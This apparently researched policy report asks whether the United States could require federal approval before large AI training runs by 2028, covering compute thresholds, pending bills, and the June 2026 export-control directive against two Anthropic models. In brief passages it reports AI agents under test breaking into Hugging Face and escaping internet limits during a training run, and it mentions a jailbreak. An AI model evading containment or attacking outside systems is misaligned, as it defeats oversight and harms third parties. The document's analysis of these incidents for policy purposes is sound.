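# Would the United States require federal approval before large AI training runs by 2028, and what would the law need?

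## What would count as a federal approval requirement for AI training

A federal approval requirement for AI training bars a company from starting to train a model above a set size until the United States government has agreed, or until a waiting period has ended without an objection. Writers on the subject often call such a rule a "gate". The United States does not appear to have one. It has a voluntary scheme in which agencies examine new models before release, and members of Congress have proposed audits, shutdown powers and licences for finished models. Commentators already use the word "licensing" for some of these, so anyone drafting a training rule, or judging whether one will pass, needs a definition that distinguishes a gate from these other measures.

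### Training runs, FLOP and frontier models

A large AI model is a vast collection of numbers, called weights, that turn an input such as a question into an output such as an answer. The weights start out random. During training, software feeds the model text, images or computer code, measures how far its output is from the right one, adjusts the weights slightly to shrink the error, and repeats this over an enormous body of data. The training run is the computation that sets or changes the weights. It always includes this first long stage. Depending on the rule, it may also include later reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the software rewards successful attempts.

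A FLOP is one floating-point operation, a single arithmetic step such as multiplying two decimal numbers. The total number of FLOP in a training run measures how much computation it used. A legal threshold applies to this total, not to FLOP per second, which measures a chip's speed. American policy has repeatedly used the figure 10^26, a one followed by 26 zeros. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 used it to decide which developers had to report to the government. President Trump rescinded that order on 20 January 2025, as the Congressional Research Service recounts in *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

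A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models of its day, and a frontier training run is a run large enough to produce one. "Most capable" is too vague for a law, and lawmakers have not settled on a single test to replace it. Some definitions use a compute threshold, a number of FLOP above which a duty applies. Others add the size of the business. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, the federal draft known as the Great American AI Act would cover only "frontier developers" with gross revenue above $50 million, while California and New York apply a revenue test only to a narrower class of large developers. Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed in June 2026, defines a "covered frontier model" by its hacking ability, not by FLOP. Two people can therefore agree that Washington should "review frontier models" but mean different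 sets of models.

Compute thresholds appeal to policymakers largely because developers plan their chips, electricity and budget in advance and can estimate the FLOP of a run before it starts. Nobody can test what a model can do until it exists, so a rule that applies before training could not rely on capability tests alone. FLOP also correlates loosely with the finished model's capabilities, and a threshold exempts small laboratories and university groups whose runs fall far below it. LawAI, a legal research organisation, called compute thresholds an "excellent initial filter" in comments on a draft California report, and recommended pairing them with capability evaluations. It also listed what a good definition needs: it should track risk, resist circumvention, be clear and allow for updating. A FLOP count is clear, but it tracks risk less well, because two runs of equal size can produce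 models that differ greatly in danger, and a better training method can produce the same abilities with less computation.

### The ladder of duties

Governments can ask more or less of a developer, and the demands form a ladder.

| Duty | Plain example | What officials can do before the run starts |
|---|---|---|
| Publishing a safety plan | A developer posts on its website how it tests its models for dangerous abilities | Read the plan |
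| Reporting | A developer tells an agency about a serious incident within 15 days | Nothing, since the report follows the event |
| Notice | A developer tells an agency on Monday that a run above 10^26 FLOP will begin on Tuesday | Ask questions, without power to delay |
| Notice-and-wait | A drug company files its plan with the Food and Drug Administration and may begin testing in people after 30 days unless the agency objects | Order a hold |
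| Affirmative approval | A utility may not start building a nuclear reactor until the Nuclear Regulatory Commission grants a construction permit | Refuse, or leave the application unanswered |

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) already requires safety plans from large developers. Ziosi (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, treats the state's choices in implementing the law as important for the rest of the country. A federal reporting requirement may come next. The charter of the White House's new AI task force proposes examining whether laboratories should be legally required to tell the government about breaches and attempts to bypass safeguards, according to the Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*.

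Only notice-and-wait and affirmative approval can stop a run before it begins. If the law requires only a published plan, a report or a bare notice, an official who is alarmed by it has to find some other legal power to act on, and the run continues in the meantime. Notice-and-wait and affirmative approval differ in what happens when the agency does nothing. Under notice-and-wait, the developer may start once the waiting period ends, so an agency with no competent reviewers would let every run through. The same agency would block every run under affirmative approval, because none could start without its consent. The choice between them therefore depends a good deal on how far a drafter trusts the agency to have competent staff.

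A shutdown power does not count as an approval requirement, because a developer can start without asking anyone. It lets an official stop something already under way, usually after harm or a near miss.

### A five-part test

A measure counts as a training approval requirement if it meets all five of these conditions:

1. It is federal and legally binding on private developers.
2. It applies before training starts.
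3. A FLOP threshold triggers it.
4. The government can refuse the run or place a hold on it.
5. A developer that violates it faces a penalty.

Approval must come before training to count here, which excludes bills that require it only before release. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, new in the week to 4 December 2026, would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, call it a full licensing regime. That is a fair description for finished models, but the developer could train the model without approval. This matters because a model can cause harm before its release. In July 2026, an agent built on OpenAI models broke into the open-source platform Hugging Face. The breach began inside an internal test of a model that OpenAI had not released, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI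 Kill Switch Bill* (2026), so a rule that applied only at release would not have covered it.

A mandatory audit is not an approval requirement, because an auditor reports on whether a company manages its risks acceptably but cannot refuse it permission to train a model. The FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July 2026, would make large developers undergo independent audits and publish transparency reports (Washington Examiner, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*). The bill as introduced recognises that training can be dangerous but does not require developers to get permission for it. Its definition of "catastrophic risk" covers a frontier model's development as well as its use, where a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026). Trahan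 has since revised the bill, and Hashim and colleagues count the new version among three that would let the government block dangerous models, though that is a different power from holding a training run.

The FLOP condition rules out triggers based on money or on capability. The AI Kill Switch Act, H.R. 9917, would cover systems whose training cost more than $100 million in computing at US cloud prices. This resembles a compute threshold because a developer can estimate cost before training, much as it estimates FLOP. But the bill would cover an operator that offers the system to others only if the operator earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year, which is impossible before the system is trained. Representative Pramila Jayapal's proposed charters depend on company value instead. Under the framework described in Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style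 Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026), Congress would have to charter any AI company valued at $1 billion or more before the company could do business. A company without a charter presumably could not train anything, but a chartered company could start any training run and would need approval only to release high-risk systems.

On a strict reading, a law that sets its threshold by training cost instead of FLOP fails the test. If it met the other four conditions, though, it would have nearly the same effect as a law that passed. A forecaster who scored it as a plain "no" would hide that, so it deserves its own entry as a near miss.

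State statutes such as SB 53 do not count as a federal approval requirement, whatever they demand, because they are not federal. The White House accord of 29 September 2026 does not count either, because it is not legally binding. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) reports that its signatories promised internal controls during training and deployment, outside auditors and board oversight, but that the accord has no formal enforcement mechanism and President Trump called it "morally binding". An analysis at Just Security, a law and policy site, notes that no voluntary arrangement can bind a developer who would rather not take part.

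The penalty also has to be large enough to deter violations. H.R. 9917 provides for fines of up to $2 million a day, and $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. At the lower rate, fines for a 90-day run would total up to $180 million, which a company racing a competitor might choose to pay rather than comply.

Executive Order 14409 is the federal measure that observers most often mistake for an approval requirement, but it meets none of the criteria for one. In the text that the Federal Register printed as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), participation is voluntary, the review comes up to 30 days before release to trusted partners, the trigger is a classified cyber benchmark, and section 3(c) rules out reading the order as authority for mandatory licensing. Some critics think the order works as a licensing system in practice. The Center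 for American Progress, in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, argues that the framework built under the order is voluntary in name only, and Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, also calls it "de facto" licensing. This is hard for outsiders to check because the administration decided not to publish the framework, as reported in Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). Even if the critics are right about the pressure on companies, the known design still concerns models nearing release, and a court has no rule to enforce when a duty exists only as pressure.

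The hardest case is the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy. Most of it concerns deployment. Government evaluators inside the companies would test models before internal or external use, and the Commerce Secretary could block release. But the draft would also let CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, require companies to set and obey limits on the growth of capabilities or on "inputs to the development of frontier models", as quoted by Hashim and colleagues. Computation is an input, so a regulator could use that clause to cap the size of training runs, and perhaps to require permission for runs above the cap. The clause alone would not count as an approval requirement, because a general limit is not a decision on a particular run. A later regulation under it might count, so forecasters would have reason to watch for one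 if the draft becomes law.

### What "by 2028" means

"By 2028" can mean before 1 January 2028, about 13 months from early December 2026, or before the end of 2028, which gives nearly 25 months. The two readings differ less than the extra year suggests, because the same president and Congress will be in office for both deadlines. President Trump's term runs to 20 January 2029, so he must sign a bill, let it become law unsigned, or be overridden by a two-thirds vote in each chamber. The Congress that convenes in January 2027, with new Democratic majorities, also sits through both deadlines. The law firm Crowell & Moring judges, in *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), that divided government leaves the scope and timing of any AI law uncertain. The later deadline would allow more time to bargain, including the weeks after the November 2028 election.

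Each reading also has to specify whether the requirement must be enacted or in force by the deadline. A requirement is enacted when a bill that contains it becomes law. It is in force once a developer who starts a run without approval would be breaking the law. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take effect only 18 months after enactment, though its emergency halting powers would take effect almost immediately. An approval requirement with the same 18-month delay would need the president's signature by the end of June 2027 to be in force before the end of 2028. It is already too late for a requirement with that delay to be in force before 1 January 2028.

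A third kind of requirement is one the president orders. An order can direct federal agencies, but it binds private developers only where an existing statute supplies the power. Just Security wrote of Executive Order 14409 that the administration could not lawfully have created a mandatory permit without invoking such a statute or getting a new one from Congress. The September order telling agencies to write "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence" is similarly limited. It imposes nothing on private parties, and only Congress can change the statutory definition, as Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) explains. An order resting on adequate existing authority could meet all five conditions and so count as a federal requirement, though not an enacted one. A president could revoke it as quickly as Trump revoked Biden's order.

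### Federal law in early December 2026

As of 4 December 2026, no federal statute, order or rule appears to require approval before a training run. Bills and discussion drafts are circulating without a clear consensus on which ideas could reach final legislation, the Associated Press reported that day in *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026). The Commerce Department issued an interim rule on 16 November, but it addressed a loophole that let Chinese developers rent restricted chips in overseas data centres, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the AI accord's signatories agreed on 3 December to hire external auditors by the end of the month. That commitment remains voluntary.

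## How approval of training differs from export controls and access restrictions

No federal rule requires a developer to get permission before training a model. In June 2026, however, the Commerce Department used export-control law to force a company to withdraw two finished models, which appears to be the closest Washington has come to switching off a frontier model. Export-control law requires a licence to send certain goods, software or technology abroad or to release them to foreign persons. Access restrictions limit who may use a model that already exists. Neither can replace training approval, because a company can train a model without transferring anything to a foreigner and before the model has any users.

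### Where the government can act

The table covers the stages of a model's development and use, from obtaining chips to serving users abroad. It describes the law as it seems to stand in early December 2026, except in the entries for the start of training, which describe how a federal approval requirement would work.

| Stage | Regulated act | Whom the rule binds | Does it reach a purely domestic developer? | If the government does nothing |
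|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip sales | Shipping advanced chips to China and other restricted destinations | Chip makers and exporters | No | The shipment stays blocked for want of a licence |
| Renting of computing power | A foreign customer's use of restricted chips over a network | Traditionally nobody; a November 2026 interim rule addresses Chinese developers' rentals overseas | No | Rentals outside that rule go ahead |
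| Start of training | Beginning a run above a compute threshold (proposed only) | The developer | Yes | Under notice-and-wait the run begins when the period ends; under affirmative approval it cannot begin |
| Internal use | Letting foreign-national staff handle or use a model, if Commerce has ordered a licence for it | The developer that received the order | No | Foreign staff stay excluded until a licence comes; with no order, work continues |
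| Release | Offering a finished model to others; federal review is voluntary | Nobody, unless a developer agrees to take part | Only if it volunteers | The release goes ahead |
| Foreign access | Giving foreign persons the use of a model that Commerce has named | The company that received the order | No | Foreign users stay excluded until a licence comes; with no order, access continues |

Export licensing is a form of affirmative approval, because a company that needs a licence has to wait for one before exporting. A drafter who used the same procedures for a training rule would also be choosing affirmative approval, perhaps unintentionally.

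Chip controls come earliest and look most like a limit on training. Since 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls within the Commerce Department, has restricted shipments of high-end graphics processors to China and other countries of concern. Large training runs depend on such chips. But the rules generally left customers in those countries free to use the same chips over the internet. Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* (2026) explains that BIS did not regard renting out computing power as an export. The interim rule of 16 November addressed part of that gap. An American company that buys or rents its chips in the United States for its own use needs no export licence, however large the training run.

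### The Fable 5 and Mythos 5 directive

Anthropic, a leading American AI developer, released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026, a week after President Trump signed Executive Order 14409. The two shared one underlying model. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public with strong safeguards and gave Mythos 5, which had fewer, only to a small number of trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity work, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Before the launch, the US government was one of the bodies that together spent thousands of hours attacking Fable 5's safeguards to find weaknesses, the company said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026).

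At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. It required a licence before any foreign person, including Anthropic's own foreign-national employees, could use either model inside or outside the United States. The company had less than ninety minutes to comply, and the letter threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to Gizmodo's *Feds' Legal Basis for Ban on Anthropic's Most Powerful Models*.

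The directive legally allowed Americans to keep using both models, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check a user's nationality in real time, so it switched the models off for everyone. Sorting users by nationality would have been hard even with more notice, because businesses had built the models into internal tools and automated agents. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* warned that a foreign employee or contractor might reach a restricted model indirectly through such a system. The directive thus affected far more users than it legally covered, and even domestic customers with no foreign staff lost access.

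Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, had found a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards. According to Rozenshtein (2026) in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said that the jailbreak could make a cyber weapon operable and that Anthropic had refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied that officials had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak. It said the jailbreak had turned up a few minor software flaws that other public models could also find.

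On 12 June, Anthropic described only the discovery of known flaws. On 30 June, it acknowledged that in one case Fable 5 had also produced code showing how to exploit one. It also said that every other model it tested, including several weaker ones, could produce the same demonstration. If that is right, withdrawing Fable 5 denied attackers very little. But Anthropic ran the tests itself, and the government's letter gave no specific reasons, so outsiders cannot easily judge how serious the danger was.

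The jailbreak may not have been the whole reason. Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, mentions a single-source report that officials also feared a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic said nobody had raised this with it. Some observers suspected retaliation, because the company was already fighting the Pentagon in court over its refusal to allow certain military uses of its models.

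Commerce eased the controls in two steps. In a second letter on 26 June, Lutnick dropped the licence requirement for Mythos 5 where the recipients were listed partners, those partners' foreign employees or Anthropic's own foreign staff. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) quotes Commerce's finding that "appropriate safeguards are in place". Fable 5 remained under control until 30 June, 18 days after the first letter, and users regained access on 1 July. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that it said blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases. It had also promised the government earlier access to future models, faster warnings about jailbreaks and computing power for joint research. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return* attributes the end of the dispute to the security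 commitments.

On the day of the partial easing, OpenAI released its newest model, GPT-5.6, first to a small group of trusted partners at the government's request. This was also an access restriction, though Commerce issued no known order. A request that the company accepts affects users outside the group in much the same way as an order, but only an order is legally binding.

Members of Congress objected to the process more than to the idea of control. On 18 June, four House members from both parties, including Jay Obernolte and Ted Lieu, sent Lutnick twelve questions in *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), a letter from Representative Liccardo's office. They asked what standard Commerce had applied, whether unrestricted models had the same capability, and who could decide to restore access. On 3 August, five senators asked in a letter that Senator Schiff's office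 (2026) published what process and standards the administration would use to restrict a model's development, as well as its release or export. They also called for a statutory framework for evaluating frontier models, but did not propose that developers seek approval to train them.

The courts never ruled on the directive. Legion LegalTech, a legal-technology company that had built its platform on Fable 5 and had employees in Canada, sued on 23 June in the federal district court in Washington, D.C. (*Legion LegalTech Corp. v. United States*, No. 1:26-cv-02225). It asked the judge to vacate the directive and argued that the government had exceeded the export-control statute and its emergency economic powers, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026). Legion dropped the case once Anthropic restored access, as its lawyers confirmed in Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn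 Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026). The suit therefore produced no judgment on whether Commerce could send a similar letter to another developer.

### The legal theory behind the letter

Commerce needed a statute that let it control the models and a way to impose the control at once, and it had a plausible case for both. It also needed a reason to treat a user's access as an export, and its case for that was weak.

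The statute is the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in Lutnick's letter. The first is a section of the Act, 50 U.S.C. 4817(b)(1), which authorises interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies essential to national security. The second is 15 C.F.R. 744.22(b), part of the Export Administration Regulations, which BIS administers under the Act. This provision lets BIS require a licence for specific exports when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will go to military-intelligence users or uses in certain countries, including China and Russia.

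Neither ground fits the directive well. The House members asked whether Commerce had followed the interagency and public notice process in section 4817(b)(2)(B) before treating the models as an emerging technology. The regulation covers a defined set of countries, but Lutnick applied it to foreign persons of every nationality, including Britons and Canadians. He also did not explain what military-intelligence use he feared, according to *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog.

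Commerce acted through an "is informed" letter, which tells one company that it now needs a licence for a particular kind of export. The requirement takes effect at once, without the public notice and comment that usually precede a federal rule. BIS has often used such letters to stop sales of chips and chip-making equipment to particular customers in China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* therefore finds nothing new in the use of such a letter, but calls this one's breadth unprecedented because it covered every foreign national anywhere in the world.

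Export law applies to items, so the models also had to be items the regulations cover. The regulations define technology as information required to develop, produce or use another item, such as a machine or software. Mayer Brown notes that Lutnick did not say which items the Claude models were required for. A model's weights are easier to classify than the model as a service, because whoever holds the weights can run a copy. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 extended export controls to weights, but the Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule and has not enforced it.

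The theory is weakest on whether a cloud user's access counts as an export. Anthropic keeps the weights on its own servers, and a user in Toronto or a French engineer in California sends questions and receives answers. Commerce relied on the deemed export rule to cover the engineer. Under 15 C.F.R. 734.13(b), releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States counts as an export to that person's country of citizenship or permanent residence. But the rule requires a release, and the engineer who chats with Fable 5 never sees its weights, design or source code.

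BIS's past statements favour the user. In 2016 it explained that seeing an item briefly does not necessarily release the technology in it, and that potential access does not either. In 2014 it advised that customers who use software in the cloud without downloading it do not receive an export of that software. The Harvard essay compares this with object code, the machine-readable form of a program. The deemed-export rule excludes object code even though a skilled person can sometimes work back from it to the source code, so the possibility of laborious extraction evidently does not amount to a release.

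Commerce could respond by pointing to distillation, in which a rival sends a model a huge number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic has accused Chinese laboratories of copying its models' capabilities this way. The response has some force as policy, because a determined customer might gain much of a model's value without obtaining its weights, but it is weaker as a legal argument, for the reason the object-code comparison suggests.

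On 15 June, the day before Bloomberg published the letter, Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, called the government's legal framework "at least ... facially plausible". He distinguished three things that Commerce might be trying to control. He thought model weights fit the framework best. In his view, a dangerous answer, such as working attack code, might count as technology because someone could use the information to build or operate a controlled item. He found it much more doubtful that the framework covered ordinary remote use of a model.

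The Harvard essay, written with access to the letter's text, rejects the argument about dangerous answers in this case because Lutnick's order named the models and not any particular outputs. It also suggests that Anthropic could have invoked an exception for widely disseminated software. The two analyses differ less than their conclusions suggest, since both consider the case for export control strong when weights are handed over and weak when people use a chatbot remotely. The directive's enormous practical effect came from restricting remote use.

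### What the Remote Access Security Act would change

The Remote Access Security Act, H.R. 2683, which the House passed in January 2026, would repair much of this weakness by adding "remote access" to the activities that Commerce can license under the Export Control Reform Act. It would cover a foreign person who uses a controlled item over a network from another location, if the Commerce Secretary determines that the use could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy. The bill would not restrict anything until BIS wrote regulations specifying which items, customers and uses need a licence.

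The bill's supporters were thinking of chips. In the Congressional Record's *Remote Access Security Act* (2026), Representative Bill Huizenga told the House that if Chinese companies cannot buy a chip, they should not be able to rent it either. Representative Michael Baumgartner, another supporter, said the bill was aimed at users from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. But its text applies to any "foreign person" and to any item under American export jurisdiction, which could include an AI model if Commerce's view of models prevails. A future Secretary might then defend something like the June directive without having to argue that a chatbot's reply releases technology.

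The bill comes close to requiring foreign developers to get approval for training on restricted chips. A Chinese developer could need a licence before it could lawfully rent a large cluster of these chips for a training run. The Senate version mentions training in connection with models that could help someone build weapons of mass destruction, carry out offensive cyber operations or conduct surveillance that undermines human rights. An American developer renting the same cluster for its own run would not need a licence.

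The bill is also evidence about current law. Senator Dave McCormick, who introduced the Senate version with Senator Ron Wyden, said that BIS "has no authority to require a license" when someone trains a model using advanced chips remotely. Opponents of the June directive could quote him in court and argue that Congress would hardly need to grant a power Commerce already had. That argument is useful but not conclusive, because legislators sometimes pass a law to remove doubt about a power an agency already has.

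The House passed H.R. 2683, the Remote Access Security Act, by 369 to 22. The Senate bill, S. 3519, went to the Banking Committee, and the measure was still pending on 25 June 2026, when the advocacy group FDD Action endorsed it in *H.R. 2683 / S. 3519, Remote Access Security Act* (2026). If it has not become law when this Congress ends in early January 2027, it lapses and must be reintroduced. An earlier version lapsed this way after the House passed it in September 2024 and the Senate did not finish acting on it.

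### How far export law could reach a training run

If Commerce wanted to stop a particular run under export law, its best option would be to restrict the foreign staff working on it. Suppose a training team includes three engineers, from India, France and Canada, who are in the United States on work visas. BIS sends the company an "is informed" letter that names the model in training and requires a licence before any foreign person receives its weights. If one of these engineers opened a saved copy of the weights to find out why the run was failing, they would be receiving controlled technology. The company would have to obtain a licence or take all three off the work. If nobody else could do their jobs, the run would stall.

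An order restricting foreign staff's access to model weights would rest on firmer law than the June directive did, because staff who handle weights receive the technology itself. The Harvard essay accepts that access to weights is probably a release. Rozenshtein also warns that such an order could exclude researchers a company needs to fix the problem that worries the government, and that over time it would make foreign talent harder to recruit.

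Export-control orders would still be a poor substitute for an approval requirement. Before a run starts, the weights are random numbers, so there is nothing in them to control. An order that applied on the first day would have to cover the training code and methods, and Commerce would have to show that these are controlled technology. Commerce would also need a national-security ground for each order, whereas an approval requirement would apply automatically to every run above the threshold. The company could respond to an order by moving foreign nationals to other projects and having a smaller team train the same model, with the same dangers.

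Export controls would not cover training by a company whose researchers are all citizens or permanent residents, if it trains on chips in Texas and gives no outsider access to the weights. Such a company exports nothing and releases nothing to a foreign person. The licence requirement in Lutnick's letter for "in-country" transfers would not apply either, since in export law the phrase refers to transfers within a foreign country. The Export Control Reform Act lets the president control some activities of Americans themselves, but these involve such things as weapons programmes and support for foreign military intelligence, not commercial training at home. The Remote Access Security Act would not change the result, because it applies only to foreign persons.

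The June directive met three of the five conditions for a training approval requirement. It was federal and binding, the government could refuse a licence, and disobedience carried penalties. But it applied after the model had been trained and released, and no FLOP threshold triggered it. Another letter of this kind would not count as a training approval requirement, even if it took a model offline for everyone. A letter that halted a training run by excluding foreign staff would be a near miss worth noting, but it would still bind only one company, and its effect would depend on whom that company employed.

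### Why some people want control before training

The argument for acting before release draws on two incidents in 2026 that happened before any release. According to the senators' letter, the July breach of Hugging Face began inside an OpenAI test, and nobody had instructed the models to attack. On 20 September, an agent in an OpenAI training run got past limits on its internet access and contacted an outside chatbot, the Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). OpenAI stopped that run. Release approval would have come too late for either incident, and an export control on foreign users would have been irrelevant to both.

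Once a model's weights exist, someone can steal or copy them, and officials cannot recall every copy. Hoefer makes a related point about export policy, writing that "you can't un-export a capability once it has proliferated". Intervening late also hurts people who depend on the product. Anthropic said the June directive amounted to recalling a model that hundreds of millions of people could use, and the senators warned that customers who fear sudden shutdowns may turn to Chinese models. Refusing to approve a run before it begins would cut off no existing users, though it could cost the developer a great deal.

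An official who reviews a training run before it starts knows much less than one who reviews a finished model. The June dispute concerned a gap in Fable 5's safeguards that Amazon's researchers could find only by testing the finished model. No application filed before training could have disclosed it. When deciding whether to approve a run, the government could judge only the run's size, the developer's security and its plans for testing.

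Opponents of an approval requirement can also argue that the two OpenAI incidents were containment failures and should be addressed with a containment rule. Congress could require developers to isolate test and training systems from outside networks, monitor the agents on them, stop a run if an agent escapes, and report the escape. Developers would not need permission to train, and the rule would not delay them. It could cover models below any compute threshold, which may matter if smaller models become capable of similar attacks. It also fits the July breach better than an approval requirement does, because approval at the start of training would have helped only if its conditions had still applied during later tests.

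Supporters of approval can reply that OpenAI already had barriers in both cases and they failed. If a containment rule lets the company judge its own barriers, the weakness may be discovered only after an escape, when a fine does nothing for the victim. Approval would require the developer to show its containment to an outside reviewer before the run began. But a containment rule could also let inspectors review the containment and shut down a system that failed inspection, without making the developer wait for a decision on every large run.

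Inspection alone does not let officials refuse a model that they still think is too dangerous to create after its containment barriers pass. People who believe that good containment can hold the next generation of models have little reason to want that power. But those who expect a model to defeat any containment its developer can build need the decision to come before training, and they would have to persuade Congress to allow a refusal based on a forecast of what the model will do.

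## Setting and measuring the compute threshold

A developer that may need approval has to estimate the FLOP of a training run before starting it. For language models, it can use a rule of thumb based on the planned number of parameters (the model's adjustable weights) and the number of tokens (word-sized pieces of text) the model will process in training.

Training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

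The six is the approximate number of arithmetic operations per weight for each training token. The software multiplies by each weight and adds the result to a running total, which takes two operations. Working out how to adjust the weights takes about twice as much arithmetic, or another four operations per weight. Many recent models use only some of their weights for any one token, and for these models the formula counts only the weights used, called "active" parameters.

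Suppose a developer plans a model with 10^12 (one trillion) active parameters and 2 × 10^13 (20 trillion) training tokens. The run will take 6 × (10^12) × (2 × 10^13), or 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP. If the developer has 100,000 chips that each sustain 4 × 10^14 FLOP per second, the cluster performs 4 × 10^19 FLOP per second. The run then lasts 3 million seconds, about 35 days.

To save memory, chips often discard intermediate results and calculate them again later, which can raise the total above the formula's figure, to about eight operations per weight per token. A run of 9 × 10^25 FLOP by the formula could therefore take 1.2 × 10^26 on the chips. A statute should state whether it counts the operations required to train the model or all the operations the chips perform, because near the threshold that choice determines whether the developer has to apply.

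### Thresholds in laws and bills

American drafters have largely copied the phrase "a quantity of computing power greater than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations", which appears in the revoked Executive Order 14110, California's SB 53 and the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026). Without the word "integer", a developer might escape the count by switching to whole-number arithmetic. The European Union's AI Act sets a lower threshold, presuming that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" when the "cumulative amount of computation used for its training" exceeds 10^25 FLOP.

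| Instrument | Compute threshold | Main duties above it | Money test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 (revoked) | 10^26, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences | Report training plans, security measures and test results to the Commerce Department | None |
| EU AI Act | 10^25 | Notify the European Commission, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents | None |
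| California SB 53 | 10^26 | Publish a safety framework, report safety incidents | Over $500 million in annual revenue for most duties |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended | 10^26 | Publish safety protocols, from 1 January 2027 | Over $500 million in annual revenue |
| Illinois SB 315 | 10^26 | Publish a safety framework from 1 January 2028, undergo annual audits | Over $500 million in annual revenue |
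| FRONTIER Act (bill) | 10^26 | Publish a report on each model at deployment, report incidents; audits and outside assessments for bigger developers | None for the lowest tier; revenue and spending tests for two higher tiers |
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (bill) | 10^26 | Submit to Energy Department testing before deployment | None |
| AI Kill Switch Act (bill) | None; training cost above $100 million | Keep the ability to shut the system down | Over $500 million earned from the system, if offered to others |

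Because of the revenue tests, crossing 10^26 often has little effect by itself. Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* notes that most of SB 53's obligations fall only on the larger companies. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* describes the same two levels of obligation in Illinois.

New York's original RAISE Act covered models above 10^26 operations only if their computing also cost more than $100 million, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). It separately covered models distilled from a frontier model. The amendment that the governor signed in March 2026 removed the cost condition and the distillation provision, and adopted California's revenue test.

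The FRONTIER Act classifies companies by AI spending as well as revenue. According to Rep. Trahan's office's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), the "large" tier covers companies with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over 36 months. The "very large" tier requires more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending, and only companies in that tier must retain a licensed outside body for continuing assessment. The draft that preceded the bill put its main duties on companies with over $500 million in annual revenue, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026), but the Future of Privacy Forum gave the draft's revenue threshold as $50 million. At the end of November, Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026)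 still described the bill as covering only models above 10^26, and Trahan had announced a rewrite but not released its text.

None of these measures makes a developer wait for permission to train. If a transparency law covers a harmless model, the developer publishes an unnecessary document. The same mistake in an approval requirement could leave 100,000 chips idle for a month, so a threshold of 10^26 that works for reporting may not work for approval.

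### How many developers would need approval

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the computation behind AI models, has identified 33 publicly disclosed models trained with an estimated 10^25 FLOP or more. The list runs to about mid-2025 and includes models from 12 developers, including the Chinese companies ByteDance and Huawei and the Saudi oil company Aramco. Another 22 models might belong on it. Only two models have numerical estimates above 10^26: xAI's Grok-3, at 4.6 × 10^26, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, at a "speculative" 1.5 × 10^26.

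The number of models above 10^26 has since risen, but it is unclear by how much. In July 2026, Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* still put it at "only a handful". Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected about 30 by the start of 2027, or about 10 if investment is slow and 80 if it is rapid. Its central estimate for 2030 is 235, which would mean nearly 70 new models a year from 2027, or five or six filings a month.

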